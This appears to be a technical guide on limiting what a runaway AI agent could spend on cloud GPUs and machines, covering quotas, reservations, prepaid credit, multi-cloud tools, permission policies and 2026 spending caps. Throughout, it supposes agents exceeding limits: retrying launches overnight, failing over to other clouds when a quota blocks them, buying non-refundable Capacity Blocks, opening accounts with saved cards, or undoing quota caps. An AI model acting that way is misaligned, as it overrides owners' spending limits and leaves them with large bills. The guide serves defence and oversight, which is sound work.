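A shortage is rarely the same everywhere, so Google's advice to try another zone may well work. Azure may refuse a request because it has too many requirements, such as a particular zone and a particular kind of disk, and Microsoft advises removing them one at a time. An agent that follows this advice could get a machine when a customer with stricter requirements couldn't. A colleague's warning that "zone 1 is full" may not help, because Azure numbers its zones differently for each subscription.

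Availability also depends on the chip. AWS sells Capacity Blocks of its eight-H100 machine in 11 ordinary regions, but it sells the B300 version in only four.

Ordinary machines could also be in short supply in 2026. InfoQ mentions users who had trouble getting even standard EC2 machines on demand, and Wccftech's *Amazon Tripled Its CPU Servers and Still Ran Out* reports a claim by Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis that Amazon and Microsoft had sold out of processors. But a runaway agent may need very little capacity. The 85 vCPUs that a new AWS account can run across the default regions are fewer than half the vCPUs in one large GPU machine. AWS also sets capacity aside for Bedrock, so an agent can still spend money on AI model calls during a GPU shortage.

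A shortage can end an accident early if the agent is using spot machines. Azure takes these back when on-demand customers need the hardware, and gives a program 30 seconds to detect this and shut down. But an agent in a loop could order more. Spot prices may not keep the bill low either. In early 2026, according to SemiAnalysis, customers were competing to pay $14 per GPU per hour for spot machines with B200s on AWS. At that rate, a machine with eight GPUs costs $112 an hour, almost the on-demand price.

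Shortages also end, sometimes quickly. The June 2025 price cut for H100 machines also took up to 33% off the older A100 machines, according to AWS's *Pricing and usage model updates for Amazon EC2 instances* (2025). Seven months later, AWS was raising reservation prices. The shortage may now be easing again. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*, from late November 2026, describes a sudden oversupply. This doesn't necessarily contradict Jassy, because large customers can commit to most of AWS's future capacity while other sellers have servers they can't rent out. But an agent that has been retrying for weeks needs only one seller with spare machines.

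### Eight machines at 3 a.m.

Suppose an AWS account has a P-family quota of 1,536 vCPUs in one region, enough for eight p5.48xlarge machines with 64 H100s in total. At 9 p.m., an agent requests all eight, but AWS has none available. The agent writes a script that retries the request every minute, then moves on to other work.

After six hours and about 360 refusals, another customer finishes a training run and releases its machines. The next request succeeds, and at 3 a.m. the account has 64 GPUs. At the on-demand price used earlier, $55.04 an hour per machine, they cost $440.32 an hour. If the owner finds them at 9 a.m., the bill is $2,641.92.

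The table gives the same calculation for other machines with eight GPUs, using prices from February to April 2026. The last column assumes the launch happens on a Saturday and nobody checks until Monday morning.

| Eight machines, 64 GPUs | Per hour | By 9 a.m. the same day | By 9 a.m. on Monday |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s on EC2 | $440 | $2,642 | $23,777 |
| H100s through SageMaker | $506 | $3,038 | $27,344 |
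| B200s on EC2 | $911 | $5,469 | $49,218 |

SageMaker is AWS's managed service for machine learning, and its price comes from Holori's *ml.p5.48xlarge*.

A quota of 16 H100s would have limited the owner's loss to $660 by 9 a.m. The 360 refusals did not reduce the loss once the machines started. They may have made waste more likely, because the script kept retrying long after the first request. If the owner had given up at midnight and finished the job some other way, the machines would still have started at 3 a.m.

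An agent may also search several regions at once to improve its chances of getting GPUs. If it runs a separate script in each of three regions, with quota for 64 GPUs in each, and all three succeed at 3 a.m., the bill reaches $7,926 by 9 a.m. Getting only some of the machines at first can also waste money. If five machines start at 1 a.m. and the job can't begin until the other three arrive at 3 a.m., the owner pays $550 for two hours of waiting.

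Two rules would prevent most of this. The script should stop at a fixed time, and the machines should shut down if no job starts on them within, say, 15 minutes. The shutdown rule would have limited the cost of 64 unwanted H100s to $110. An agent that searches several regions should also use a single script for all of them that stops at the first success.

### Reservations charge for idle machines

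A customer can avoid the overnight wait by reserving hardware. The reservation secures the machines but costs money even if nobody uses them.

| Arrangement | Quota that applies | What idle machines cost |
|---|---|---|
| AWS capacity reservation | On-demand vCPU quota | The on-demand price |
| AWS Capacity Block | A separate quota, with at most 64 machines per block and 256 in total | The full price, paid in advance |
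| Google Cloud reservation | The project's GPU quotas | The normal price |
| Azure capacity reservation | vCPU quotas | The pay-as-you-go price |

If the overnight agent had reserved the eight H100 machines on demand at 3 a.m. and never launched anything, the owner would still have owed $2,642 by 9 a.m. A preview feature on Azure lets up to 100 subscriptions share a reservation, but the subscription that owns the reservation pays for whatever the others leave unused.

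Capacity Blocks are harder to undo. A customer may find one that starts within 30 minutes, but can't cancel, move or split it. In US regions, eight H100 machines cost $332 an hour this way, about 25% less than on demand. A one-day block costs $7,973, the price of about 18 hours on demand. An agent that needs the GPUs for only six hours therefore spends three times as much on a block as it would on demand, and an owner who later finds the mistake can't get a refund.

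AWS starts shutting down the block's machines at 11:00 UTC on the final day, so they can't run unnoticed for another month. But AWS (2026) sells blocks of up to 64 machines for up to six months. At $112.32 an hour for each B300 machine, the largest block would cost about $31.4 million for 182 days. Almost any payment method would reject that charge, so AWS wouldn't schedule the block. A one-day block of a single H100 machine, however, costs $997, which many company cards would accept.

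Providers often require a commitment for their newest chips. AWS at first sold its B200 machines only through Capacity Blocks, and Google has no standard quota for H200s or B200s. Aran Khanna, whose company Archera insures cloud commitments, says in *Cloud cost management gets insurance backing in the AI era* (Stevens, 2026) that getting a B300 means signing for two years and paying 25% to 30% in advance. Khanna was discussing smaller GPU clouds and has insurance to sell, so the terms may be less strict elsewhere.

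This makes a shortage risky in a way that a full quota isn't. A refused launch incurs no charge, but an agent told to find GPUs may respond by making a purchase that nobody can reverse. On AWS, buying a Capacity Block is a separate action from launching a machine, and most agents can do their work without permission to buy one.

### Why teams hold more quota than they need

A team can take an available GPU only if it already has the quota. Quota approval may take days, and by then another customer may have the GPU. Unused quota costs nothing, so a team that needs 64 GPUs has a good reason to get quota for 64 in several regions and use whichever region has them first.

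Microsoft's guide encourages similar behaviour by advising customers to keep old subscriptions, because a new one might have to wait for access to a restricted region or zone. Customers hold on to machines for the same reason. SemiAnalysis found that those who had on-demand GPUs wouldn't give them up, even after prices rose. An agent that knows about the shortage might also leave its machines running between jobs, though eight idle H100 machines cost $10,568 a day.

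The value of surplus quota depends on how severe the shortage is. The table is for a hypothetical team with quota for 64 GPUs in each of five regions, assuming each region's supply is independent of the others.

| Chance that a region has 64 free GPUs | Chance with quota in one region | Chance that at least one of five has them | Chance that all five have them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (severe shortage) | 10% | 41% | 0.001% |
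| 80% (good supply) | 80% | 99.97% | 33% |

In a severe shortage, the extra quota makes the team about four times as likely to get its GPUs, and a runaway agent has almost no chance of filling all five regions. When supply is good, the team gains much less, but the agent has a one-in-three chance of being able to run 320 GPUs at $2,202 an hour. Real regions aren't independent, because the same customers search all of them, so the benefit in a shortage is probably smaller than the table suggests.

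A team may therefore request surplus quota in the spring, when it is useful and fairly safe, and still have it in the autumn. By then GPU supply has improved, so an agent can spend far more under the same quota.

On Google Cloud, a team can hold quota for 64 GPUs in each of five regions and cap its total across all regions at 64. An agent can then look for GPUs in all five regions but never run more than the job needs. AWS has no cap across regions, so each extra region with quota for 64 H100s adds $440 an hour to what a runaway agent could spend.

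## Can an agent rent GPUs elsewhere?

An agent with credentials for an account at another provider can rent GPUs there, and those GPUs don't count towards a hyperscaler's quota. Some smaller providers also give new customers much higher GPU quotas than the hyperscalers do. A new AWS account can't launch any GPUs, but in May 2026 the default quotas at Nebius, a cloud company that specialises in AI, allowed a new customer 72 H100s and H200s.

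### What a new customer can launch

Runpod, Lambda, Nebius and CoreWeave are GPU clouds that rent out machines mainly for AI work. Vast.ai is a marketplace where machine owners set their own prices. The table draws on Runpod's *Billing overview*, Lambda's *Managing billing*, Nebius' *Quotas in Compute*, Vast.ai's *Billing* and CoreWeave's guide to quotas.

| Provider | What a new customer can launch | Default limit | Payment | Check before the first GPU |
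|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runpod | Machines for which the account holds an hour's credit | $80 an hour across all resources | Prepaid, from $10 | A payment, with a possible identity check for cryptocurrency |
| Lambda | On-demand machines; large clusters need approval | No spending limit in its billing guides | Weekly invoice | A major credit card from a supported country, with a $10 test charge |
| Nebius | Up to 32 H100s and 40 H200s (May 2026) | GPU quotas per region | Card charged monthly, or sooner if spending is high | A Google, GitHub or Microsoft login, a card and a $25 payment |
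| CoreWeave | Nothing until its sales team approves the organisation | Quotas per machine type and zone; no published defaults | Invoice | Approval by the sales team |
| Vast.ai | Machines on offer, paid from credit | No spending limit in its billing guide | Prepaid | A verified email address and a payment |

Runpod's default limit is the only one in the table set in money. It gives the maximum spending rate, R, directly, so the owner doesn't need to work out which machine costs the most. Runpod says the limit is meant to protect customers from misconfigured workloads and runaway processes. An account could still spend $57,600 over 30 days if someone kept paying, and Runpod raises the limit automatically as the account builds up a history.

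The Nebius quotas allow much faster spending. In June 2026, gpu-cost.pages.dev's *Nebius GPU rental pricing* (2026) listed H100s at $3.85 an hour and H200s at $4.50, so all 72 GPUs would have cost $303 an hour. Nebius changed its prices in October and has since divided its quotas into two tiers, so the GPU count and the hourly cost may both be out of date. New accounts start on the lower tier. Nebius may move them to the higher one based on their usage, and doesn't notify them when it does.

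In the May guide, the only limit on spot machines was their number, 128 in most regions. If each had eight GPUs, that would be 1,024 GPUs in one region, probably far more than Nebius would have free. Nebius now lets spot prices rise above the on-demand rate, and customers who want a ceiling have to set a maximum price themselves.

Nebius lowers a customer's quota if usage stays well below it for a long time. It first emails a warning and usually waits two days, and it never lowers a quota below the default. This limits how much unused quota a team can build up during a GPU shortage and then forget about.

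CoreWeave has the strictest initial check, because a person has to approve the customer. After that, its quotas are unusual in allowing part of an oversized request. If an agent with quota for ten machines mistakenly asks for 64, CoreWeave accepts ten and discards the other 54, whereas Google Cloud would refuse the whole request. If the hardware isn't free, the request for ten waits in a queue, so the agent doesn't need a script that keeps retrying.

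According to its 2024 documentation, Lambda limited launch requests to one every ten seconds and most other requests to one a second. The launch limit is a twentieth of the sustained launch rate on AWS, but it still allows 360 requests an hour.

### Eight GPUs left running for a weekend

Suppose an agent starts a machine with eight H100s at 6 p.m. on Friday. The job crashes a few minutes later, but the machine stays up, and nobody checks until 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours after the launch. At $3.85 an hour per GPU, the machine costs $30.80 an hour.

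| Account | When the GPUs stop | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Prepaid, $100 balance, no automatic top-up | Friday, about 9:15 p.m. | About $100 |
| Prepaid, $100 balance, automatic top-ups of $100 | Monday, 9 a.m. | $1,940 |
| Billed later, owner checks on Monday | Monday, 9 a.m. | $1,940 |
| Billed later, owner notices after a week | The next Friday, 6 p.m. | $5,174 |

The first row describes an ordinary experience. A Runpod employee admits to forgetting "once or twice" to stop a machine before bed and finding the balance drained in the morning.

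A quota limits only the rate of spending, but a prepaid balance, B, limits the total:

damage ≤ B

The formula no longer includes T. The hourly price doesn't matter either, because a machine that costs twice as much empties the balance in half the time. The owner also doesn't have to predict whether the agent will waste the money on GPUs, disks or data transfer, as long as the provider charges all three to the same balance.

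Spending can go slightly over the cap. Runpod bills every five minutes, and this machine costs $2.57 in that time. Disks keep costing money after the GPUs stop. Vast.ai lets established accounts go below zero for a short time before it deletes their data, and accounts that normally spend more can go further below zero.

A bigger drawback is that the provider can't tell a forgotten machine from a useful one. When the balance reaches $0, Runpod stops every machine on the account and deletes the data of any machine without a network volume, a disk that exists separately from the machine. If the owner caps the loss at $100, a three-day training run could stop after a few hours and lose its results, so the agent should save its work to a network volume.

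### Why a card limit isn't the same as prepaid credit

Using a card with little money on it is unlikely to give an owner the same protection on a billed-later account. Lambda rejects prepaid and debit cards, and Crusoe, another specialised GPU cloud, also asks for a credit card that isn't prepaid (*Create an account*). A low limit on an ordinary credit card doesn't reduce what the customer owes. Lambda's older documentation, from 2024, warned that after four failed charges it might suspend the account and terminate its machines, and would eventually refer the debt for collection.

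Lambda customers can also miss the spending. According to Lambda's *Billing*, invoices arrive weekly and cover the previous week. A promotional or refunded credit balance doesn't fall until the weekly billing cycle ends, so a customer who checked only that balance before then would think nothing was running. Lambda's usage page shows the spending sooner.

Nebius takes $25 at the start and adds it to the customer's balance, but the service isn't prepaid, because the balance can go negative. Nebius' *How to pay with a bank card* explains that the company charges the card at the start of the month or when spending reaches a threshold. Nebius' *How a billing threshold works* describes the threshold only as the point that triggers a charge, not as a spending cap. The machines keep running if the charge succeeds, but Nebius may suspend the account if it fails.

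### How automatic top-up removes the cap

With automatic top-up, the provider charges a saved card whenever the balance runs low. In the weekend example, 19 charges of $100 would keep the machine running until Monday, and the owner would lose as much as on an account billed later. Customers have good reason to turn this feature on, since it keeps their jobs from stopping for lack of credit.

Runpod attempts at most one top-up an hour. If A is the amount of each top-up and n the number that go through, then

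damage ≤ B + A × n

and n can't be much more than the number of hours. The size of the top-up therefore works as an hourly spending limit, which an owner can use. Suppose the owner sets top-ups of $25, to start when the balance falls to $25. The machine costs $30.80 an hour, more than the top-ups can replace, so the balance runs out after about seven hours and five top-ups. The loss is $225 instead of $1,940. The same setting would also stop a legitimate job, so it suits accounts where the agent normally runs something cheaper.

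Vast.ai can charge a saved card even when automatic top-up is off. The GPUs stop when the balance reaches zero, but disk charges for the stopped machines can keep pushing it below zero, and Vast.ai periodically charges the card to cover the debt. If there is no saved card, Vast.ai deletes the machines and their data.

### Tools that move on to the next cloud

SkyPilot is a tool that runs AI jobs on whichever clouds a customer has set up. It spares people the work of searching for scarce GPUs by hand. SkyPilot's *Provisioning Compute* describes what happens when someone asks for a machine:

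1. SkyPilot compares prices across the configured clouds and picks the cheapest.
2. If that cloud has no hardware free or the quota is full, SkyPilot tries the cloud's other regions.
3. If every region fails, it moves to the next cheapest cloud.

By default, SkyPilot tries another provider when one can't supply the GPUs. In its example, a user requests eight A100s. Azure is cheapest at $27.20 an hour but can't supply them, so SkyPilot gets them from Google Cloud for $29.39. It asks the user to confirm before the first attempt, but not again when it changes provider.

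SkyPilot treats a full quota like a shortage and looks for a machine elsewhere. This is convenient for a person who wants a GPU, but an agent that would have stopped and reported a quota error may never encounter one. An owner who deliberately kept the Azure quota low would learn that the agent had rented a GPU from Google only when the bill arrived.

A single launch stops at the first cloud that accepts it. An agent that keeps launching machines can use the combined limits of several accounts, because its requests move to another account when one reaches its limit. Nebius offers SkyPilot as a managed service, and customers can give it their credentials for AWS, Google Cloud or Runpod. Suppose a customer connects AWS and Runpod, and an agent keeps ordering machines with eight H100s all weekend. The AWS price is the $55.04 used earlier, and Runpod's is assumed to match Nebius's $3.85 per GPU.

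| Account | Limit | Machines | Cost per hour | Most it could cost in 63 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 384 vCPUs for the P family | 2 | $110.08 | $6,935 |
| Nebius | 32 H100s | 4 | $123.20 | $7,762 |
| Runpod, no automatic top-up | $80 an hour, $100 balance | 2 | $61.60 | $100 |
| All three | | 8 | $294.88 | $14,797 |

The AWS quota would have held the loss to $6,935 if AWS had been the only account. Adding Nebius more than doubled it, while the prepaid account added $100. For any set of accounts, the ceiling is

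damage ≤ (sum of R × T for accounts billed later) + (sum of B for prepaid accounts)

where the prepaid accounts have no automatic top-up.

A user can confine SkyPilot to a particular cloud, region or zone by naming it in the request. This prevents accidents, but it doesn't firmly limit an agent that writes its own requests. Leaving a cloud's credentials out of SkyPilot is a firmer limit.

### Products that let agents order GPUs

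Several companies already offer software that helps agents rent GPUs. SkyPilot's *Agent Skills* describes official instructions that coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex can use to launch clusters and manage cloud resources. CoreWeave publishes skills that let agents create clusters and add machines to them. Nebius has an MCP server, still in preview, through which a coding agent can get GPUs. The agent runs commands with the user's own profile, so it presumably has the user's permissions.

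Nous Research's *Lambda Labs Gpu Cloud* is an optional skill for the company's Hermes agent. It covers renting machines from Lambda and also gives the agent alternatives for other needs. It recommends SkyPilot, Runpod and Vast.ai, with Vast.ai for the lowest prices.

The Nous Research skill begins with someone creating a Lambda account and adding a payment method. The SkyPilot, CoreWeave and Nebius products also work through accounts a customer has already set up. None of them gives an agent its own money, so the account owner can still control the spending.

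### Listing what an agent can reach

An owner who wants to know the most an agent could spend should list every account and payment method the agent can reach, including keys in configuration files and open browser sessions. Some are easy to miss, such as a Hugging Face login that was given to the agent to download models but may also let it rent GPUs. Hugging Face's *Pricing and Billing* says that any user with a positive credit balance can run jobs on the company's hardware, and the monthly credits in a paid subscription count towards that balance. Nebius customers sign in with Google, GitHub or Microsoft, so an agent using a browser signed in to one of those may be able to open the Nebius console too.

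| What the agent can reach | Limit to set |
|---|---|
| Runpod account | A small balance, with automatic top-up off or smaller than the hourly cost of the machines |
| Vast.ai account | A small balance, automatic top-up off, and no saved card if losing the data is acceptable |
| Nebius account | Lower quotas, a maximum price for spot machines, and a profile without the admin role |
| CoreWeave account | A quota no larger than the job needs, agreed with CoreWeave |
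| Lambda account | A key that the agent has only while it needs it, and a daily check of the usage page |
| Hugging Face account | A small credit balance |
| Company card saved in a browser | Remove it, or require a person to approve each payment |

Nebius customers can request a lower quota to control their costs, and only administrators can change quotas, so an agent without that role can't undo the reduction. The payment card belongs on the list even if the company has no account with any GPU cloud. A card and an existing Google login cover most of what Nebius requires from a new customer, so an agent might be able to open an account itself. That account would start with the default quotas, which nobody at the company would have seen.

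## How can an operator set tighter limits than the defaults?

On Google Cloud, an operator can lower a quota in the console. AWS requires a support case to do this. On Azure, enterprise customers can move unused quota out of a subscription, but they can't simply reduce it. An operator who can't lower a quota can give the agent a new account, deny it permission to launch large machines, or use one of the spending caps that Google and AWS introduced in 2026.

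### Lowering a quota at each provider

| | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Support case | Console, command line or API | Transfer to a quota group |
| Limits on using it | AWS has to agree | Some services don't allow it | Enterprise customers only |
| Lowest value | Up to AWS | Below the default | The amount in use |
| Published time | None | None | None, but no approval needed |

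Customers can't lower a quota with AWS's ordinary request form, because the new value must be greater than the current one. AWS's *Request a Quota Increase with Service Quotas* stated this rule in 2023, and it still applied in April 2026. To get a decrease, a customer has to open a support case that names the quota and the region. AWS's guide covers only increases, so the customer can't know in advance how long the case will take or whether AWS will agree. AWS could also automatically raise the quota again later.

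It is usually easier to give the agent a new AWS account, where the quotas start low, and request exactly what the agent needs.

Google calls lowering a quota "capping usage". The operator enters a value below the default on the same screen used for increases. A single API request can cover every region. An example in Google Cloud's *Implement common use cases* cuts a quota for TPUs, Google's own AI chips, from 20 to 10 in each of four regions.

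That example may not work as written, because Google has two safety checks on decreases. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Quotas V1 API*, one checks that the new limit isn't below current use, and the other checks that it isn't more than 10% below the old limit. Under the second check, an operator would need 27 requests to get from 100 vCPUs to 9, and could go no lower, because a cut from 9 to 8 is 11%. In practice, a large cut means overriding the check, which an older Google Cloud command allows with a "force" option.

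An agent that can change quotas can undo such a cap. According to Google Cloud, however, a beta interface lets the administrator of a parent folder or organisation impose a limit that the project's own settings cannot exceed.

On Azure, a request for a lower quota returns an error. Enterprise customers can get the same effect with a quota group, as Microsoft's *Azure Quota Groups* explains:

1. An administrator creates a group, which starts with a limit of 0.
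2. The administrator adds the agent's subscription, which keeps its existing quota at first.
3. The administrator transfers unused vCPUs from the subscription to the group, for one region and one machine family at a time.

Azure still checks each launch against the subscription's own quota, so the agent can't use the quota the administrator has transferred to the group. If the subscription had 350 vCPUs of D-series quota, the administrator could transfer 330 to the group and leave 20. The administrator would have to do the same for every other VM family the agent could use, or the agent could switch to one of those.

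Microsoft limits quota groups to Enterprise Agreement and internal subscriptions, though its operations guide also includes enterprise customers on the newer Microsoft Customer Agreement. Pay-as-you-go customers can't use quota groups and have to keep their limit of 20 vCPUs per region.

### What happens to machines above the new limit?

If an operator lowers a quota below current use, existing machines almost certainly keep running. AWS and Google describe quotas as blocking new requests, and neither they nor Azure mention shutting down machines to fit a lower limit. This situation shouldn't arise on Azure, because customers can transfer only unused quota.

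Lowering a quota can block new launches, but it doesn't stop machines that are already running. Suppose an agent is running 40 vCPUs when its owner lowers the quota to 20. The machines keep costing $2.02 an hour at the m7i price used earlier, and the owner has to stop 24 vCPUs' worth before anyone can launch another 4-vCPU machine.

### A quota for an agent that needs two machines

Suppose an agent looks after a small web service that runs on two machines with 4 vCPUs each. During a deployment it starts two new machines before removing the old ones, so it briefly has four. One spare machine is worth allowing, in case another fails partway through:

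quota = (most machines at once + 1 spare) × vCPUs per machine = (4 + 1) × 4 = 20

At the m7i price, 20 vCPUs cost $1.01 an hour, or $63.50 for the 63 hours from Friday evening to Monday morning. The two machines the owner wants account for $25.40 of that, so the agent could waste at most $38.10 on machines.

That holds only if the agent can't launch machines in other regions. On a new AWS account, the other 16 default regions allow 5 vCPUs each, which adds $254 to the weekend's maximum, four times as much as the region the agent is supposed to use.

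| What the agent can use | vCPUs | Maximum for 63 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 20 vCPUs in one region, none elsewhere | 20 | $64 |
| AWS, 20 in one region and 5 in each of 16 others | 100 | $318 |
| Azure pay-as-you-go, default quota in 16 regions | 320 | $1,016 |
| AWS, older account with 1,152 in one region | 1,152 | $3,658 |
| Azure Enterprise Agreement, default quota in 16 regions | 5,600 | $17,781 |

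On Google Cloud, two requests might be enough for each machine type, one to set the quota to 0 in all regions and another to set it to 20 in the region in use. The quota for total GPUs across all regions can stay at 0, its starting value in many new projects. On Azure, an enterprise customer can transfer the whole unused quota for each region and VM family. On AWS, the operator would need to open a support case for each of the 16 regions, so a permission rule is much less work.

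The refusal described in *Automatically-generated 0-value compute quotas* named the blocked region, which could lead an agent to try another region. The agent's instructions should therefore list the region it is allowed to use.

The next table shows which jobs would succeed under a quota of 20 in one region and 0 elsewhere.

| Job | vCPUs needed at the peak | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Normal running | 8 | Succeeds |
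| Deployment | 16 | Succeeds |
| Deployment in which one machine fails and needs replacing | 20 | Succeeds |
| Second deployment before the first has finished | 24 | Fails |
| Busy day that needs six machines | 24 | Fails |
| One 16-vCPU machine for a data migration | 24 | Fails |
| Move to another region during an outage | 8 in the new region | Fails |
| Any job that needs a GPU | Depends on the machine | Fails |

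If a tighter limit makes overlapping deployments fail, that is probably a good thing, since they are often a sign of a loop. A data migration that hits the limit can wait for someone to approve a temporary increase. Failures on a busy day or during an outage are more serious, because customers are trying to use the service then.

### Refusing large machines through permissions

If AWS won't lower a quota, the operator can restrict which machines the agent may launch. This policy allows two small types in one region:

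```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": "ec2:RunInstances",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:ec2:*:*:instance/*",
      "Condition": {
        "StringNotEquals": {
          "ec2:InstanceType": ["m7i.large", "m7i.xlarge"]
        }
      }
    },
    {
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": "ec2:RunInstances",
      "Resource": "*",
      "Condition": {
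        "StringNotEquals": {"aws:RequestedRegion": "us-east-1"}
      }
    },
    {
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": "ec2:ModifyInstanceAttribute",
      "Resource": "*"
    }
  ]
}
```

The last statement prevents an agent from launching a small machine, stopping it and changing it to a larger type. The region rule blocks only launches, so the agent can still find and delete machines in other regions. Autoscaling groups launch machines under their own role, so the operator should test whether the rule covers these launches or deny the agent permission to create such groups. Azure Policy and Google Cloud's organisation policies can also restrict machine types.

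This policy works well for GPUs. If an old project left an account with 192 vCPUs of P-family quota, the policy stops the agent from using it, which prevents a possible $114 an hour in charges.

For ordinary machines, limiting the size of each machine is a poor substitute for a lower quota, because it doesn't limit how many an agent can launch. An agent with a quota of 1,152 vCPUs could still launch 288 machines with 4 vCPUs each, which would cost $58.06 an hour, the same as 36 large ones.

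### What a low quota costs

The biggest worry with setting quotas to 0 outside the main region is recovery. If the main region fails, the service stays down until the provider approves an increase, which may take a couple of days on AWS. Keeping 8 vCPUs of quota in one backup region would let the service restart there and would add only $25.40 to the most an agent could spend in a weekend. That seems well worth it for any service with paying customers.

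A tight quota can also stop someone from replacing a machine. On Azure, five 4-vCPU machines that were switched off months ago would still fill a 20-vCPU quota and prevent any launch.

A low quota can also harm other people who share an account with the agent. Suppose the company's online shop normally uses 8 of the 20 vCPUs and the agent fills the other 12. The shop then can't add a machine when it gets busy. With a quota of 1,152 vCPUs, the shop could have grown as usual, and the company would have received a larger bill. A low quota in a shared account therefore protects the budget but puts everyone else's work at risk, which is a strong reason to give the agent its own account or project.

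Getting quota back can be hard for a small customer. In *Multiple service quotas suddenly and drastically reduced*, a customer on Google's forum reported that several quotas had dropped in March without any action on their part. The customer couldn't open a support case without a paid plan. An operator who lowers a quota on purpose should find out, before an emergency, how to raise it again.

### The spending caps of 2026

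Google announced its Spend Caps on 28 July 2026, and AWS announced its project spend limits on 16 September. Both set limits in dollars per month, but they cover very different things.

| | Quota | AWS spend limit | Google Cloud spend cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | All customers | A limited number of customers, on paid plans | Public preview; not for customers who buy through a reseller |
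| Scope | One kind of resource, usually in one region | One project | One service in one project |
| Services covered | Those with a suitable quota | The project's resources | Gemini API, Agent Platform (formerly Vertex AI), Cloud Run and Cloud Run functions |
| Delay | None | Not stated | Minutes for AI services |
| What stops | New launches | All resources in the project | New requests to that service |
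| Data | Not affected | Kept, then deleted after 90 days without action | Kept |

Google's spend caps don't cover Compute Engine, its virtual-machine service, so they can't stop an agent from launching machines. They suit spending that vCPU quotas don't limit, especially AI model calls. Nambi (2026), in *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls*, gives runaway models and infinite loops as reasons for making the cap act within minutes.

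The customer still pays for usage during the delay, according to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*. If L is the cap and d the delay in hours, then

damage ≤ L + R × d

The agent in the earlier example spends $600 an hour on model calls. If a $200 cap takes effect ten minutes late, the owner pays up to $300, plus the cost of requests already in progress. Google therefore advises setting the cap a little below the true maximum. Fixed charges for resources that stay in place, such as storage, also continue.

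Google Cloud automatically lifts the cap at the start of the next month and resets the spending total to zero. An agent that hits a $200 cap on 31 October and keeps retrying can start spending another $200 on 1 November. If someone lifts the cap manually, it won't apply again that month unless they also raise the amount.

AWS's limit is much broader. AWS describes it as the most a customer will pay per month for a project, before tax. Its rules for restarting a paused project include the phrase "usage that was not charged", which suggests that AWS doesn't charge for usage above the limit. If so, the owner's loss can't exceed L, however slowly AWS reacts.

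The lowest limit AWS allows is $20 or its estimate of likely spending, whichever is greater. An owner who discovers a runaway agent therefore can't set a low limit until they have stopped its machines, so it is better to set one before the agent starts.

AWS also offers three optional controls that act before the limit:

| Days before the limit, roughly | What AWS does | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
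| 7 | Blocks new resources | Autoscaling can't add machines |
| 5 | Pauses idle machines, databases and AI endpoints | A rarely used machine may be off when needed |
| 4 | Pauses the resources that cost most | AWS terminates virtual machines after copying their disks, and may delete a custom AI model |

These controls depend on a forecast measured in days, so they suit an agent that accumulates machines slowly but may act too late for one that could spend the whole limit overnight. The idle check is even slower, because a machine has to sit almost unused for 14 days. An idle machine with eight H100s would cost $18,493 in that time, although the spend limit should stop it sooner.

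Customers without access to the new limits can install Budget Controls for AWS, which AWS publishes on GitHub. The first version, released in September 2024, covered only EC2 machines. AWS has since added some databases, notebook machines and search clusters, but storage and networking may still incur charges after the limit is reached.

A quota is still useful under a spending cap. Suppose the owner of the two-machine service sets an AWS limit of $400 a month, against normal costs of about $290. With a quota of 1,152 vCPUs, a runaway agent could spend $400 in under seven hours, and AWS would then pause everything, including the web service. A quota of 20 would stretch that to more than 16 days, giving the owner a good chance of noticing before the service goes down.

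### Should hard caps be the default?

In *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, Willison (2026) argues that every service with usage-based charges should cut customers off at a set amount by default, because coding agents have made it very easy to create things that cost money. A warning email isn't enough, since the customer may be asleep when it arrives. Customers who want no cap could tick a clearly worded box accepting responsibility for the charges. Willison would also like agents to recommend providers with hard caps and to warn beginners about services without them.

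AWS customers have wanted a hard spending limit for years. *The Sky's the Limit* (2023) compared such a limit to a prepaid debit card and explained that a customer who reaches it can't use anything in the account until the next payment period or until they raise the limit.

The main objection to a cap is that it stops spending from a successful product launch as well as from a runaway agent, so it may shut down a working shop on its best sales day of the year. Donald, in *Why "[Billing Update] Gemini API usage tier updates and billing caps"*, objected to Google's caps on Gemini spending for this reason and asked why Google couldn't "just charge us and let us pay".

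Willison expects most businesses and individuals would rather see errors than a surprise bill of more than $10,000. This is a guess, but a plausible one for individuals and small firms. A company that earns $50,000 an hour from its website would choose the bill, and it has the staff to find the opt-out box. The people who never look at the settings are mostly those who can least afford the loss, so the default should protect them.

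Separate projects make the choice easier, since a cap on the agent's project doesn't affect the shop's. AWS recommends its limits for experiments and learning, and for production only where a brief pause is acceptable. But an agent that deploys the shop needs access to the shop's project, so the owner has to decide whether an outage or the bill would be worse. The owner should also make sure someone reads the emails, because AWS permanently deletes a paused project's data after 90 days if nobody responds.

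## Can quota usage warn of a runaway agent in time?

Quota usage can reveal a runaway agent within minutes, but only if the operator has set up an alarm. The usual threshold of 80% works badly on very small and very large quotas. In the example below, an agent starts a large machine every five minutes. An alarm on sudden growth fires when the agent has spent less than a dollar, while a budget alert could arrive after it has spent $1,443.

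### Launch records, quota usage and billing data

Launch logs are usually the quickest way to detect an unwanted machine. According to InfoQ, CloudTrail, AWS's log of requests to its services, records a launch within minutes. Google Cloud and Azure keep similar logs. InfoQ recommends that, before giving an agent its first credential, users set alerts for requests to launch machines, deploy CloudFormation templates or call AI models.

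The cost of the same launch can take up to a day to appear in AWS's billing data. AWS Budgets, which sends budget alerts, updates up to three times a day but relies on that delayed data. The DN42 operator learned of the spending from a card charge.

Quota usage is normally available much sooner than billing data, though the delay depends on the provider and the tool.

### What each provider offers

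The table draws on AWS's *CloudWatch usage metrics* (2025), Google Cloud's *Set up quota alerts and monitoring* and Microsoft's *Create alerts for quotas*. The delay for AWS's notifications comes from Wittig of the AWS blog cloudonaut. The shorter interval for Google comes from *Automating GCP quota monitoring across multiple projects* (2026), by engineers at the Norwegian retailer Coop.

| | AWS CloudWatch alarm | AWS usage notification | Google Cloud alert | Azure quota alert |
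|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Customer chooses | 80% and 95% | Customer chooses | Customer chooses; 80% by default |
| Speed | New figures every minute | 1–3 hours to detect a full quota | New figures every 5–15 minutes, or once a day | A check every 5, 10 or 15 minutes |
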